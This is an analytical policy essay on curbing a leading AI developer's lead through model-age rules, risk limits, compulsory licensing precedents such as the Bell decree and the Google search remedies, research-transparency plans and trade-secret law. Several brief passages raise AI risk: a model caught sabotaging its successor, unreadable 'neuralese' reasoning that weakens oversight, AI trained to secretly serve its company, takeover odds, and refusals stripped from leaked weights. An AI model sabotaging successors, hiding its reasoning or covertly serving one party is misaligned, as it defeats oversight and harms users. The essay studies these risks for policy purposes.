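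The model-age rule can also weaken a lead that is just starting to reinforce itself. Suppose two developers had equally good models nine months ago and one has since moved 10 points ahead. Normally the leader's researchers could use the better model at once. Under the rule, both developers would have equally good AI for research, so the new lead could not help the leader's research for nine months. A lead that had stood at 10 points for years would be unaffected, because the leader's older models would also be 10 points better.

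A rival could reduce even that advantage by using the leader's models, which may have been on sale to the public for months before the leader is allowed to use them for research. But the leader could refuse to supply competitors, as OpenAI plans to do with Cursor. Rivals would then have to rely on their own older models or on open-weight ones.

A reader of the proposals objected that capabilities could build up for nine months without real-world evidence of whether the new models were safe to use in research. The reader also thought it would be hard to say when training ends. If every change to the weights restarted the clock, a company might delay a safety correction to avoid another nine-month wait, but if small changes did not count, it could call a major upgrade a small one.

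A limit on capability would avoid the question of dates by banning research use of any model above a certain score. If the threshold stayed fixed, the leader and its rivals would eventually all use equally capable AI for research. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could keep a threshold permanently fixed on its own only if the threshold were fairly high.

### The gap between internal and public models

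According to CSET, developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. IFP warns that if automated research widened the gap between internal and public models, the leading company could gain great economic power or a decisive advantage in areas such as cyber operations and persuasion.

The model-age rule would probably reverse the gap. If a model finished training in January and went on sale in March, customers would have it seven months before the company could use it for research in October. Outsiders would have time to discover its faults, and rivals would know roughly what the leader's researchers were about to use. But the rule does not guarantee release, because a company could keep a model from the public, wait nine months and then use it internally.

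A direct limit could bar a company from using a model internally for more than, say, three months before releasing it. An auditor would compare the dates of the model's first internal use and its release, which is easier than classifying research. But companies might release unsafe models to avoid losing them as research tools. The law could instead make them stop using a model internally if it wasn't ready for release by the deadline, with exceptions for testing and for defensive work such as finding software flaws. A disclosure rule would be milder, and one reader noted that California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

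### Limits based on assessed risk

AI Futures Project considers all these rules imperfect substitutes for limiting risk itself, which it would prefer if the government could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. Zvi finds this the most interesting of the options, though harder to carry out.

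A risk limit would reward precautions that a compute minimum would not, such as using a safer but less efficient model design or withdrawing a model caught trying to sabotage its successor. IFP similarly wants restrictions to begin only when research crosses a carefully chosen risk threshold, and wants to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies.

AI Futures Project's illustrative limit allows each of three companies a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If the risks were independent, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The organization acknowledges that this is enormously high, but its example assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. With five companies at the same limit, the combined risk over 17 months would be 57%, so a regulator would have to lower each company's limit to keep it at 40%.

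Limits on how compute is used could narrow or widen a lead. They might restrict the leader first if its more capable models are more dangerous. But the leader might also use its greater wealth to buy better safeguards and continue while rivals had to stop.

The government would also have more opportunity to favour one company. AI Futures Project would average the assessors' estimates with the same weights for every company, but officials who knew roughly what each assessor would say could still choose weights that suited a favoured company. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.5% and the company fails, but with weights of 50%, 40% and 10% the average is 0.95% and it passes. Officials should therefore fix the weights before the assessments begin.

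Compute minimums, like compute caps, are harder to abuse, and an official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. They still leave auditors some discretion over which safety code a company could keep secret and, under the model-age rule, over what counts as AI research. A company that suspected favouritism would need a right to have another auditor or a court review such decisions well before its next model was due.

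## What happened when dominant firms were made to license or share?

Forced sharing has a much longer record than compute caps or limits on how compute is used. Governments began making companies license their patents about a century ago, and courts and regulators are now trying to make Google share its search data. Economists who studied the patent cases found that other inventors built more on the licensed technology. But in the best-documented case, almost all the gains came outside the market the dominant firm controlled.

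### The Bell decree

In 1949 the US government sued American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), the parent of the Bell System. Bell's operating companies controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. They bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which used the research of Bell Laboratories. The government accused Bell of shutting out other equipment makers by signing exclusive contracts and refusing to license its patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies.

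The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied hard against a break-up. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. Bell kept its structure, but it had to license all its existing patents royalty-free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. About 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell did not compete.

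To measure the effect, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, since a citation suggests that one invention builds on another. The comparison group in the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), consists of exactly matched patents that Bell did not own. The estimated effect of the decree is

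(change in citations to Bell patents) − (change in citations to matched patents).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as the general growth of electronics. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years. That is about 1,000 extra citations, or roughly one for every eight licensed patents. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%, while large, old companies increased theirs by only about 6%. A likely reason is that large companies could already negotiate licences with Bell and small ones could not. By a rough calculation, the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars.

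The decree also seems to have drawn more inventors into the affected fields. Patenting in those fields rose by 25% in five years compared with similar fields, and kept rising afterwards. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with letting the independent semiconductor industry "really get started".

Citations are an imperfect measure because they count patented inventions and miss products that reached customers. Inventors might also have started citing Bell's patents in place of similar ones without inventing anything more. Watzinger and colleagues tested for this and found it did not explain the increase.

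### Why telecommunications hardly changed

About 3,300 of the free patents concerned telecommunications, the market the lawsuit was meant to open, but follow-on invention there did not increase. A company could now use Bell's technology to make telephones, but it still needed buyers, and the main buyers of telephone equipment were Bell's operating companies. According to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, the operating companies even refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made.

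Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing does little against a firm that can still exclude its rivals, unless the government also changes the firm's structure. The historical record supports this explanation, but comparing industries can't rule out others. For example, the decree confined Bell to telecommunications, and Bell moved more of its research there, which may have made it harder to compete with.

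The decree therefore helped American innovation greatly but did little to reduce Bell's lead over other telephone companies. A government that forced an AI developer to license its technology could likewise bring about many new products in other industries while leaving the same company at the frontier.

### German patents and the owners' own research

During the First World War, the Trading with the Enemy Act allowed the US government to license German-owned patents to American firms without the owners' consent. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and compared the growth of American invention in technologies with and without these licences. Licensing increased domestic invention by 20%. The comparison removes changes that affected the whole chemical industry, but it would overstate the effect if officials had mostly licensed patents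 in fields where American invention was about to grow anyway.

These effects are moderate, and licensing does not always have an effect. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study that found a 50% increase in follow-on work after courts invalidated patents, and a study of gene patents that found no increase. The 50% figure may be high because companies tend to fight in court over the most important patents.

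The usual objection to compulsory licensing is that a company will do less research if it expects to share the results. Bell did reduce its own follow-on work on the licensed patents, but other companies increased theirs by more. Bell was unusual, though, and probably cut back so little because it was a monopolist whose rate of return the government regulated. It also gave up many patents it had no use for. In 1934 a federal investigation found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of the inventions they covered.

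More surprisingly, Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany was 28% higher in fields of technology where the United States had licensed German patents. War-related demand had steered licensing towards fields with weaker prospects, so the true effect may have been larger. But because the result compares fields, it does not show that each company that lost control of a patent went on to do more research.

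The Bell decree and the wartime licences applied to inventions that already existed, and the owners had little reason to foresee them when they did the research. Neither tested a permanent duty to share future discoveries, which could discourage research much more. Suppose an AI developer spends $100 million to find a better training method, which earns it an extra $20 million a month until rivals have it too. It would need five months to recover its money. If the law made it share every such method after three months, it would lose $40 million and might not do the research at all.

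### Google's search data in the United States

Google improves its search engine by recording what people search for and which results they choose, a version of the data advantage described earlier. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally kept its monopoly. Google had paid more than $20 billion a year to Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default on their devices.

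In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share data with its competitors and to license its search results and text advertisements to them. According to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), Google must share its index, a database of websites and their contents, along with data on users' queries, the ranking of results and how users respond to them. Competitors can show the licensed results and advertisements as their own, which is known as syndication. A competitor may use syndicated results for at most 40% of its queries in the first year and a declining share over the five-year licence, so it has to build up its own search engine.

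Mehta's order gives some of Google's rivals a one-time snapshot of search data to help them build competing search engines or AI products, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Google wants the appeal court to exclude companies such as OpenAI. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes Google's argument that these companies are already "succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history". The argument has some force here because, if OpenAI were the leading AI developer, data meant to weaken Google's position in search could strengthen OpenAI's position in AI.

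In November 2026 the technical committee overseeing the remedies told the court that AI companies could receive syndicated results without using them for "grounding" (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Grounding means giving a model fresh information from the web so it can answer more accurately.

The process has been slow. The remedies took effect in February 2026, but by May nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for deciding which companies qualify. That month Mehta declined to suspend the order during the appeal because sharing was still months away. The government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing begins, and Google can then ask again for a suspension. The appeal court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

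Even if competitors get the data, they may have the same trouble as the telephone makers of the 1950s. Google can still pay to be the default search engine, in contracts now limited to a year, and Mehta accepted that no other company could outbid it. Soon after his final judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini models into Siri. Sharma therefore expects the limits on default contracts to achieve little and has more hope for data and syndication. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government has appealed against the part of the judgment that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others.

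### Europe's search-data duty

The EU tried to reach the same goal by regulation. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to share data with rival search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The data covers users' queries, the results they saw, how those results were ranked and which ones users clicked. The gatekeeper must first anonymise any personal data. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

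Google offered a dataset the day before the sharing duty began, but hardly anyone took it. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed it word for word in the previous 13 months. This removed at least 90% of unique queries. A small search engine sees common queries often enough to learn from its own users, so it most needs data on the rare ones. Google also released each quarter's data a quarter late, which made it 4.5 months old on average.

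After two years of talks, the European Commission specified in July 2026 how Google must comply. The table compares Google's offer with the new terms in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| Term | Google's offer | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | Potentially as little as seven days |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer online search |
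| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Price | Based on the value of the data | Google's extra costs plus a limited return on capital |
| Privacy threshold | 30 users who typed the same query | 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language |

The new privacy threshold allows many more rare queries through, even though it looks stricter, because the 1,000 users need not have searched for the same thing. Google must also remove names, account details and exact times, along with queries that are very long or contain rare words. A recipient must keep the data separate from its other data and pass an independent audit before it gets access, another within six months and then one every year.

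To receive the data, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out companies that want the data only for other purposes, but they also exclude the smallest newcomers.

An AI company may use the data to improve its chatbot's search function, including the system that finds web pages to ground the chatbot's answers. It may not use the data to train general-purpose models or to copy Google's results systematically. Google does not have to share its algorithms. The duty could therefore help a rival chatbot attract customers, which would strengthen the rival's revenue loop, but it does not directly help the rival build a more capable model.

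On the same day, the Commission also addressed access to users by ordering Google to let rival AI assistants use Android features that Google's own assistant uses, such as voice activation. Users will begin to benefit in July 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This resembles making Bell connect other companies' telephones, which the 1956 decree did not achieve.

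There is no evidence yet of how well this works. Google challenged both decisions on 28 September 2026, arguing that they endanger users' privacy and security (Mint, *Google challenges EU search-data order*, 2026). It has also asked the court for interim measures (Cybernews, *Google takes EU to court over data access*, 2026). Unless the court intervenes, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, 34 months after the duty began. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, warned that the anonymisation method might not transfer easily to other cases. Chatbot conversations, for instance, could be much harder to anonymise than short search queries.

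### What carries over to frontier AI

Patents are public, so the 1956 decree gave companies permission to use inventions they could already read about. Algorithmic secrets exist in private code, records of experiments and researchers' memories, so a developer would first have to disclose them. The government could count Bell's patents, but it has no list of a developer's secrets to check a disclosure against. Even for search data that Google already stored, the Commission's explanation of what to share and how runs to more than 300 pages.

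Written descriptions may not be enough either, because an order that covered only documents would miss some of what makes a method work. Moore linked the growth of the semiconductor industry partly to people who left Bell Laboratories, such as Gordon Teal, who went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, who founded his own company. AI researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers.

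Disclosure is also permanent. If a higher court cancels a patent licence, the owner can enforce the patent again, but a competitor that has learned a secret will still know it. Google made this argument when it asked to delay data sharing, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to'*. A court would therefore have good reason to suspend an order to share AI secrets until the developer had finished its appeals.

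Such a delay would hurt rivals more than it would have hurt Bell's licensees. The transistor was nine years old when Bell had to license it for free, and new companies could still build an industry on it. AI methods lose their value much sooner. If the best methods become three times as efficient each year, a method that is 4.5 months old needs about 1.5 times as much compute as the newest one. After 34 months, the time between the start of the EU's search-data duty and the planned delivery of usable data, it needs about 22 times as much. By then rivals would probably have found something better themselves.

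A licence also does not supply chips, so sharing methods can weaken the research loop but does not stop the revenue loop. In the two-firm example, the leader has 4.74 times as much compute as its rival after three years. If its methods also get twice as much from each unit of compute, its combined advantage is about 9.5 to one, or almost 15 points on the Epoch index. Sharing all its methods would reduce that advantage to 4.74 to one, still about 10 points. If the leader also shared every later improvement but kept adding compute at the same rate, its advantage would return to 9.5 to one in about 29 months.

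Start-ups and individual inventors made the most of Bell's patents, but few start-ups or inventors today could pay for a frontier training run. They might use an AI developer's methods to build specialised products, which would benefit the public without bringing them close to the leader. Companies that already had large data centres would be best placed to use shared methods to compete at the frontier.

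In one respect, sharing might work better in AI than it did in telecommunications. A telephone maker needed access to Bell's network to succeed, but an AI developer could use a shared training method to speed up its own research even if the leader had most of the customers. A leader that also controlled the developer's supply of compute could still hold it back, much as Bell held back other telephone makers by refusing to connect their telephones.

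## What could a leading AI developer be made to share?

A government could make a leading AI developer share access to its model, safety findings, user data, research methods or model weights. Sharing access gives away the least, and sharing weights the most. Only methods and weights would do much to help a rival reach the frontier, and no government can take them back once a rival has them.

| What the leader shares | Main effect | Can anyone undo it? |
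|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Other companies build on the leader's product | Yes, though customers keep the outputs they have collected |
| Safety findings | Everyone can avoid the same mistakes, and rivals learn a little about the leader's systems | No, but few would want to |
| User data | Rivals improve their products | Only in part, because a rival keeps what its models have already learned |
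| Research methods | Rivals get more capability from their own compute | No |
| Model weights | Rivals get the leader's current model at once | No |

### Equal use of the model

Many companies build products on a model they rent from its developer, and the developer often sells a competing product. The developer can cut these companies off, as OpenAI plans to do with Cursor. It can also put them at a disadvantage while still serving them, by answering their requests more slowly than those from its own product, refusing more of them at busy times or holding back new features. If its AI assistant chooses tools for users, the developer can also steer users towards its own tools.

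*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes three "neutral inference" duties for a leading AI developer. The developer would have to give similar outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to keep routing records showing which tools its model could have used, which one it used, and whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, with a fast way to settle disputes.

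Auditors could test service quality by sending the same requests through the developer's product and through its paid interface. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap above about 15% that lasts a week, whether in the slowest response times or in the share of requests refused. For example, if 95% of requests finished within four seconds in the developer's coding tool but within five seconds in a competitor's, and this lasted a week, the developer would have to explain the 25% gap. The explanation may be innocent, such as the developer's tool running in the same building as the model.

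The price of access affects how tempting it is to degrade the service. Besanson (2026), in a companion paper also titled *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells access to its competitors. In simplified form, worse service for them pays if

(profit per customer of its own product) × (customers who switch to it) > (price of access) × (access sales lost).

Suppose a developer degrades the access it sells to rivals, and 1,000 of their customers switch to the developer's own product. If each brings in $100, the developer gains $100,000. If it also sells 15,000 fewer units of access at $10 each, it loses $150,000 and has no reason to degrade the service. If a regulator halves the price of access, the loss falls to $75,000 and degrading the service becomes profitable. A regulator that limits the price of access therefore also needs to set rules on its quality.

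Besanson would apply the duties only to a developer that met four conditions: other companies depend heavily on its model, it competes with them in several kinds of product, they would find it costly to switch, and audits show that it discriminates. Each condition has a numerical threshold. In his April 2026 assessment, Google and OpenAI met all four. Anthropic met one in consumer products and three in coding tools, where nobody had yet measured a gap in service. But the gaps he gives for Google and OpenAI come from his own model, not an audit, so they do not show the discrimination his test requires. He presents the figures as a rough comparison of risk.

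The test is also a poor guide to who leads at the frontier. It would have covered Google, which Artificial Analysis ranked seventh among developers by September. Anthropic would only have been under observation, although it had the highest-scoring model at the end of that month. Neutral inference protects companies that build on models, and it might strengthen the leader's revenue loop by keeping those companies as customers. It could help a rival developer that used the model for research or trained on its outputs, but it would not apply to a model that the leader kept for its own researchers.

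Developers sometimes have good safety reasons to restrict access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Besanson would allow such restrictions if the developer publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need and states the conditions for wider release. He judged that Anthropic met these requirements, partly because its partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

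The *Trinko* decision makes it unlikely that US courts would impose such duties on their own. Besanson and Celani note that the EU's gatekeeper rules already limit how far a company may favour its own services. They propose enforcing neutral inference through regular audits and penalties based on a developer's inference revenue.

### Safety findings and user data

Outsiders currently learn about a developer's safety problems mostly on the developer's terms. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how METR gathered information for its Frontier Risk Report. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether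 anyone knows of an unlocked door. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a few METR employees could see and discuss everything that went into the report.

A duty to share safety findings would help outsiders most if it covered evidence as well as conclusions. The evidence may also help rivals, since a test of whether a training method makes a model deceptive also reveals something about the method. This is a minor drawback if the purpose is to limit a lead. A larger problem is that companies required to publish every result might avoid tests that could embarrass them. The law would therefore have to require certain tests as well as publication.

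Sharing user data would reveal more about the leader's business, but Korinek and Vipra found that this data is not the main source of better models. Recent conversations could show a rival where its chatbot fails and what customers want. They could also expose private information. A milder rule would let users take their own history to another chatbot and stop sharing it at any time. This would help a rival win customers without giving it everyone's data.

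### Total research transparency

*AI 2040* goes much further and proposes publishing almost everything that AI researchers know. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo described this "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. The principle is part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, but a country could adopt parts of it alone.

The plan separates data centres that serve customers from those used for training and experiments. Technology companies would still own and run the research centres, while American and Chinese auditors made sure each company logged its work. The logs would go into two databases inside each centre. One would hold code, prompts, the AI's written reasoning and most other records, and anyone could request information from it. The other would hold model weights, the internal calculations of running models,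 much of the training data and some training settings. No one, including the company's own researchers, could look inside the second database.

Whatever left the research centre would also go into a free public archive. To make it harder to smuggle weights out, the plan limits outgoing information to about one megabyte per second and auctions the capacity. The limit is weak protection by itself, because a thief with the whole connection could remove a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about 12 days. Public inspection of the traffic would have to detect the theft before the transfer finished.

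As well as reading shared material, anyone could buy compute inside a research centre and get the same access as a frontier developer's own staff. A university team could run experiments on a half-trained model, follow the progress of a training run or have an AI analyse the records. A company with 200 units of compute could still run far more experiments than a team that can afford only one unit.

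AI Futures Project compares this plan with two more secretive ones. In "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a guarded site and auditors publish redacted reports. Researchers can go home, however, taking what they have learned with them. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors stay on the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside. All three plans let finished models move to the data centres that serve customers.

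The project's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak are very rough, and its members say they are not security experts. The last column of the table applies the estimates to a leader whose secret methods get twice as much capability from each unit of compute. It assumes that every leak reaches the rival and reduces the leader's advantage proportionally on a logarithmic scale.

| Plan | Estimated share of progress that leaks | Leader's remaining advantage from methods |
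|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | 1.26 to 1 |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | 1.44 to 1 |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | 1.82 to 1 |

Even with full transparency, a third of the progress stays with the developer, partly because some of it consists of better datasets that are too large to send out. A fourth option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, so that there are no new methods to leak.

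Shared methods would not remove the leader's advantage in compute. In the two-firm example, suppose better methods improve the rival's products so much that its compute doubles every year, like the leader's. The ratio then stays at two to one, so the lead stops reinforcing itself but does not shrink. To catch up within three years, the rival would have to multiply its compute by about 2.5 each year.

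Governments that can see research still have to decide what to do about it. According to one critique of the AI Futures Project plan, public knowledge of how developers train AI would be welcome, but the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban the work, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents settle the dispute through bargaining and threats. Within one country, an agency could make such decisions under ordinary law, so this objection applies mainly to the international version.

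### Would sharing end the race?

AI Futures Project argues that total research transparency would remove much of the reason to race. Developers now look for better methods partly because a secret method gives them an advantage over competitors. If they had to publish new methods immediately, they would lose that advantage.

The project's example is "neuralese", a way for AI to reason in numbers that people cannot read. Many researchers think that readable reasoning helps them notice dangerous behaviour, but each company still has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor does so first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, a company could avoid neuralese, knowing that nobody else was secretly pursuing it. It would also gain little by going first, because competitors would immediately have the same method. If only government auditors could see the research, the company might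 still hope for a private advantage and try to persuade the government that the method was safe.

Requiring companies to share their discoveries would also weaken the incentive to do useful research. A company that can get its competitors' discoveries for free may prefer to wait for them. AI Futures Project accepts this loss for capabilities research because it wants methods to improve slowly. A government that mainly wanted more competition would have more reason to worry about the lost research.

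A large developer might keep doing research even if it had to share the results. Suppose a new method costs $300 million to find and cuts compute costs by 10%. A leader that spends $4 billion on compute would save $400 million, so the research would still be profitable unless sharing it lost the leader more than $100 million of business to competitors. A rival that spends $2 billion would save only $200 million, so it would wait for the leader to do the work. Sharing might therefore leave the leader paying for most of the research while its rivals used the results.

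Developers could also start competing on compute instead of methods. If every developer has the same methods, the one with the most chips has the best chance of building the best model, so developers would have even more reason to spend on chips. The compute cap in *AI 2040* limits this, but a law that only required sharing would not. The argument that sharing ends the race is therefore much weaker without a cap.

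No government has tested total research transparency on AI. The Bell decree is a limited precedent, because its royalty-free licences covered only patents that Bell already had. Transparency would make future discoveries free too, and companies would know this before deciding what to study.

Published methods would also help secret projects, which have no duty to publish their own. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a project that would otherwise be two years behind could get nine times as much from its chips. On the estimate given earlier, a secret project might divert 0.5% of the world's compute. With the published methods, it could use that share to do what would have taken 4.5% with its older ones.

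AI Futures Project mainly proposes slowing the discovery of new methods, because it thinks keeping them from a determined state would be extremely difficult. It also thinks that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that public scrutiny would improve regulation. Forethought suggests that developers could favour methods that work only with very large amounts of compute, and could design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's chips. Both measures would help keep methods from secret projects, but they would also make sharing less useful to small competitors.

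Foreign governments would benefit too. Forethought worries that *AI 2040* would let China catch up with American methods and then compete from a much stronger position if the agreement collapsed. The Planned Obsolescence post favours total transparency but expects that the United States would lose much of its lead and companies would lose most of the value of their secrets. It therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Companies would resist. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic of the plan, describing its measures as "expropriations and forced IP diffusion". AI Futures Project replies that the plan does not nationalise AI companies, but agrees that it would greatly reduce their profits in the short run.

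### Model weights

Sharing the weights would help a rival fastest. A rival whose best model was 10 points behind the leader's on the Epoch index could switch to the leader's model the day it received the weights. If each point raises research effort by about 9%, as estimated earlier, the switch would give the rival about 2.4 times as much research effort. This benefit would fade as the leader trained new models, unless it had to share those too.

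Weights are much easier to misuse than published methods. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. Building a similar model from published code would require enough compute for the whole training run. AI Futures Project therefore recommends publishing methods while keeping advanced weights secure.

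The plan also treats a company's methods as more useful than its weights for checking a model. Training records could show whether the company had taught its AI to secretly serve the company's interests, whereas weights are numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Some readers of the plan disagreed, because researchers already have tools that examine a model through its weights, and much of the training data would stay hidden under the plan. Outsiders could check a model best if they had both the training records and the weights.

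Copies of open-weight models spread quickly. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. It notes that few studies have measured the economic benefits of such models. Download counts make it clear that a recall would fail, though they do not show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

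A government could avoid some of the danger by letting approved rivals use the weights only inside a secure data centre. A rival could then adapt the leader's model and sell access to the result without taking a copy. The government could end this arrangement, unlike a public release. But each additional user would increase the risk of theft, and a rival that depended on the leader's weights might never learn to build a frontier model of its own.

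### Trade secrets and compensation

An American law that mandated sharing would have to deal with trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research institute, defines a trade secret as information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it secret. Training methods, datasets and weights can qualify. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as private property.

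That rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to be allowed to sell pesticides. The law let the EPA publish some of a company's data and use the data to assess a competitor's product. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data.

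| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It made no promise of confidentiality | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | It promised to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After that | It announced the sharing rules in advance | No |

A sharing duty is therefore easier to defend for methods a developer invents after the law takes effect than for those it already has. But Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while American AI developers generally need no such permission to train or sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. Congress might have to create a licence for frontier AI, or attach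 the duty to something else developers want from the government.

The other parts of the ruling are more favourable to sharing. Monsanto objected that the law took its data for the benefit of competitors, not the public. The Supreme Court held that Congress could legitimately aim to increase competition and avoid wasteful repetition of research. It also held that a company could seek compensation afterwards, so a judge should not block the whole programme in advance.

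Compensating the leader for its methods could still defeat the purpose of making it share them. If a court awarded $10 billion to a leader that spends $30 billion a year on new models, the award would cover a third of a year's spending. The leader could use the money to buy more compute, replacing its lost advantage in methods with a larger one in chips. Royalties from rivals would have the same effect and would also leave the rivals with less to spend.

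Congress might set the terms as it did in the pesticide law, which gave a company ten years of exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient. For 15 years after other data was submitted, competitors could rely on it only if they offered to pay. If the two sides could not agree on a price, either could ask for binding arbitration. A data owner that refused to take part lost its claim to payment. These periods suited an industry in which a new product took 14 to 22 years to develop. In AI, exclusive use would have to last only months, and arbitration would have to finish almost as quickly.

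The pesticide law also let the EPA disclose health, safety and environmental data, but not manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The EPA could not give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar AI law would make safety findings public but keep most research methods confidential. It would be easier to pass than a law requiring total research transparency, but it would do much less to help rivals catch up.

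A California law known as AB 2013 imposes a far smaller duty. It requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, including the sources, the amount and whether the data contain personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's argument that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to its models.

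In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described trade secrets in general terms without showing what was distinctive about its own datasets. The judge accepted that details of datasets could in principle be trade secrets, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its separate claim that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed.

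Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that xAI's case was weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. They could hardly publish their training code as easily. A developer ordered to disclose its code could identify exactly what it was losing, so its claim for compensation would be much stronger than xAI's.

A federal agency could not simply publish trade secrets that it had collected for another purpose, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority. A court can order a firm to share after finding that it broke antitrust law, as in the Google search case, but it has no such basis for an order against a developer that built its lead lawfully. Congress would have to pass a new law to impose a general duty on that developer to share its methods or weights.

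## Could public compute keep rivals at the frontier?

Public compute can help a leading developer's rivals without restricting the leader. As of late 2026, no public programme is large and concentrated enough to keep a rival at the frontier by itself, and most exist for other purposes.

### Three aims for public compute

Academic researchers need compute to test ideas, study models and train students. A project may need only a few hundred chips for a few weeks, so a programme for researchers can serve many projects at once. Small companies and public bodies need an alternative to commercial clouds that they can rely on every day, mostly for adapting and running existing models. A rival frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for itself, year after year.

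One site cannot easily serve all three groups. If 500 users share 100,000 H100 chips equally, each gets 200. A training run as large as the biggest of 2025 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) would occupy the whole site for about 58 days. If final training runs take 10% of a developer's R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the experiments and other research behind that one model would occupy the site for about 17 more months.

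### The programmes in late 2026

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers, educators and students access to compute, data and models from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. It has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The NSF is now making it permanent, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), but a Senate bill to establish it in law is still pending.

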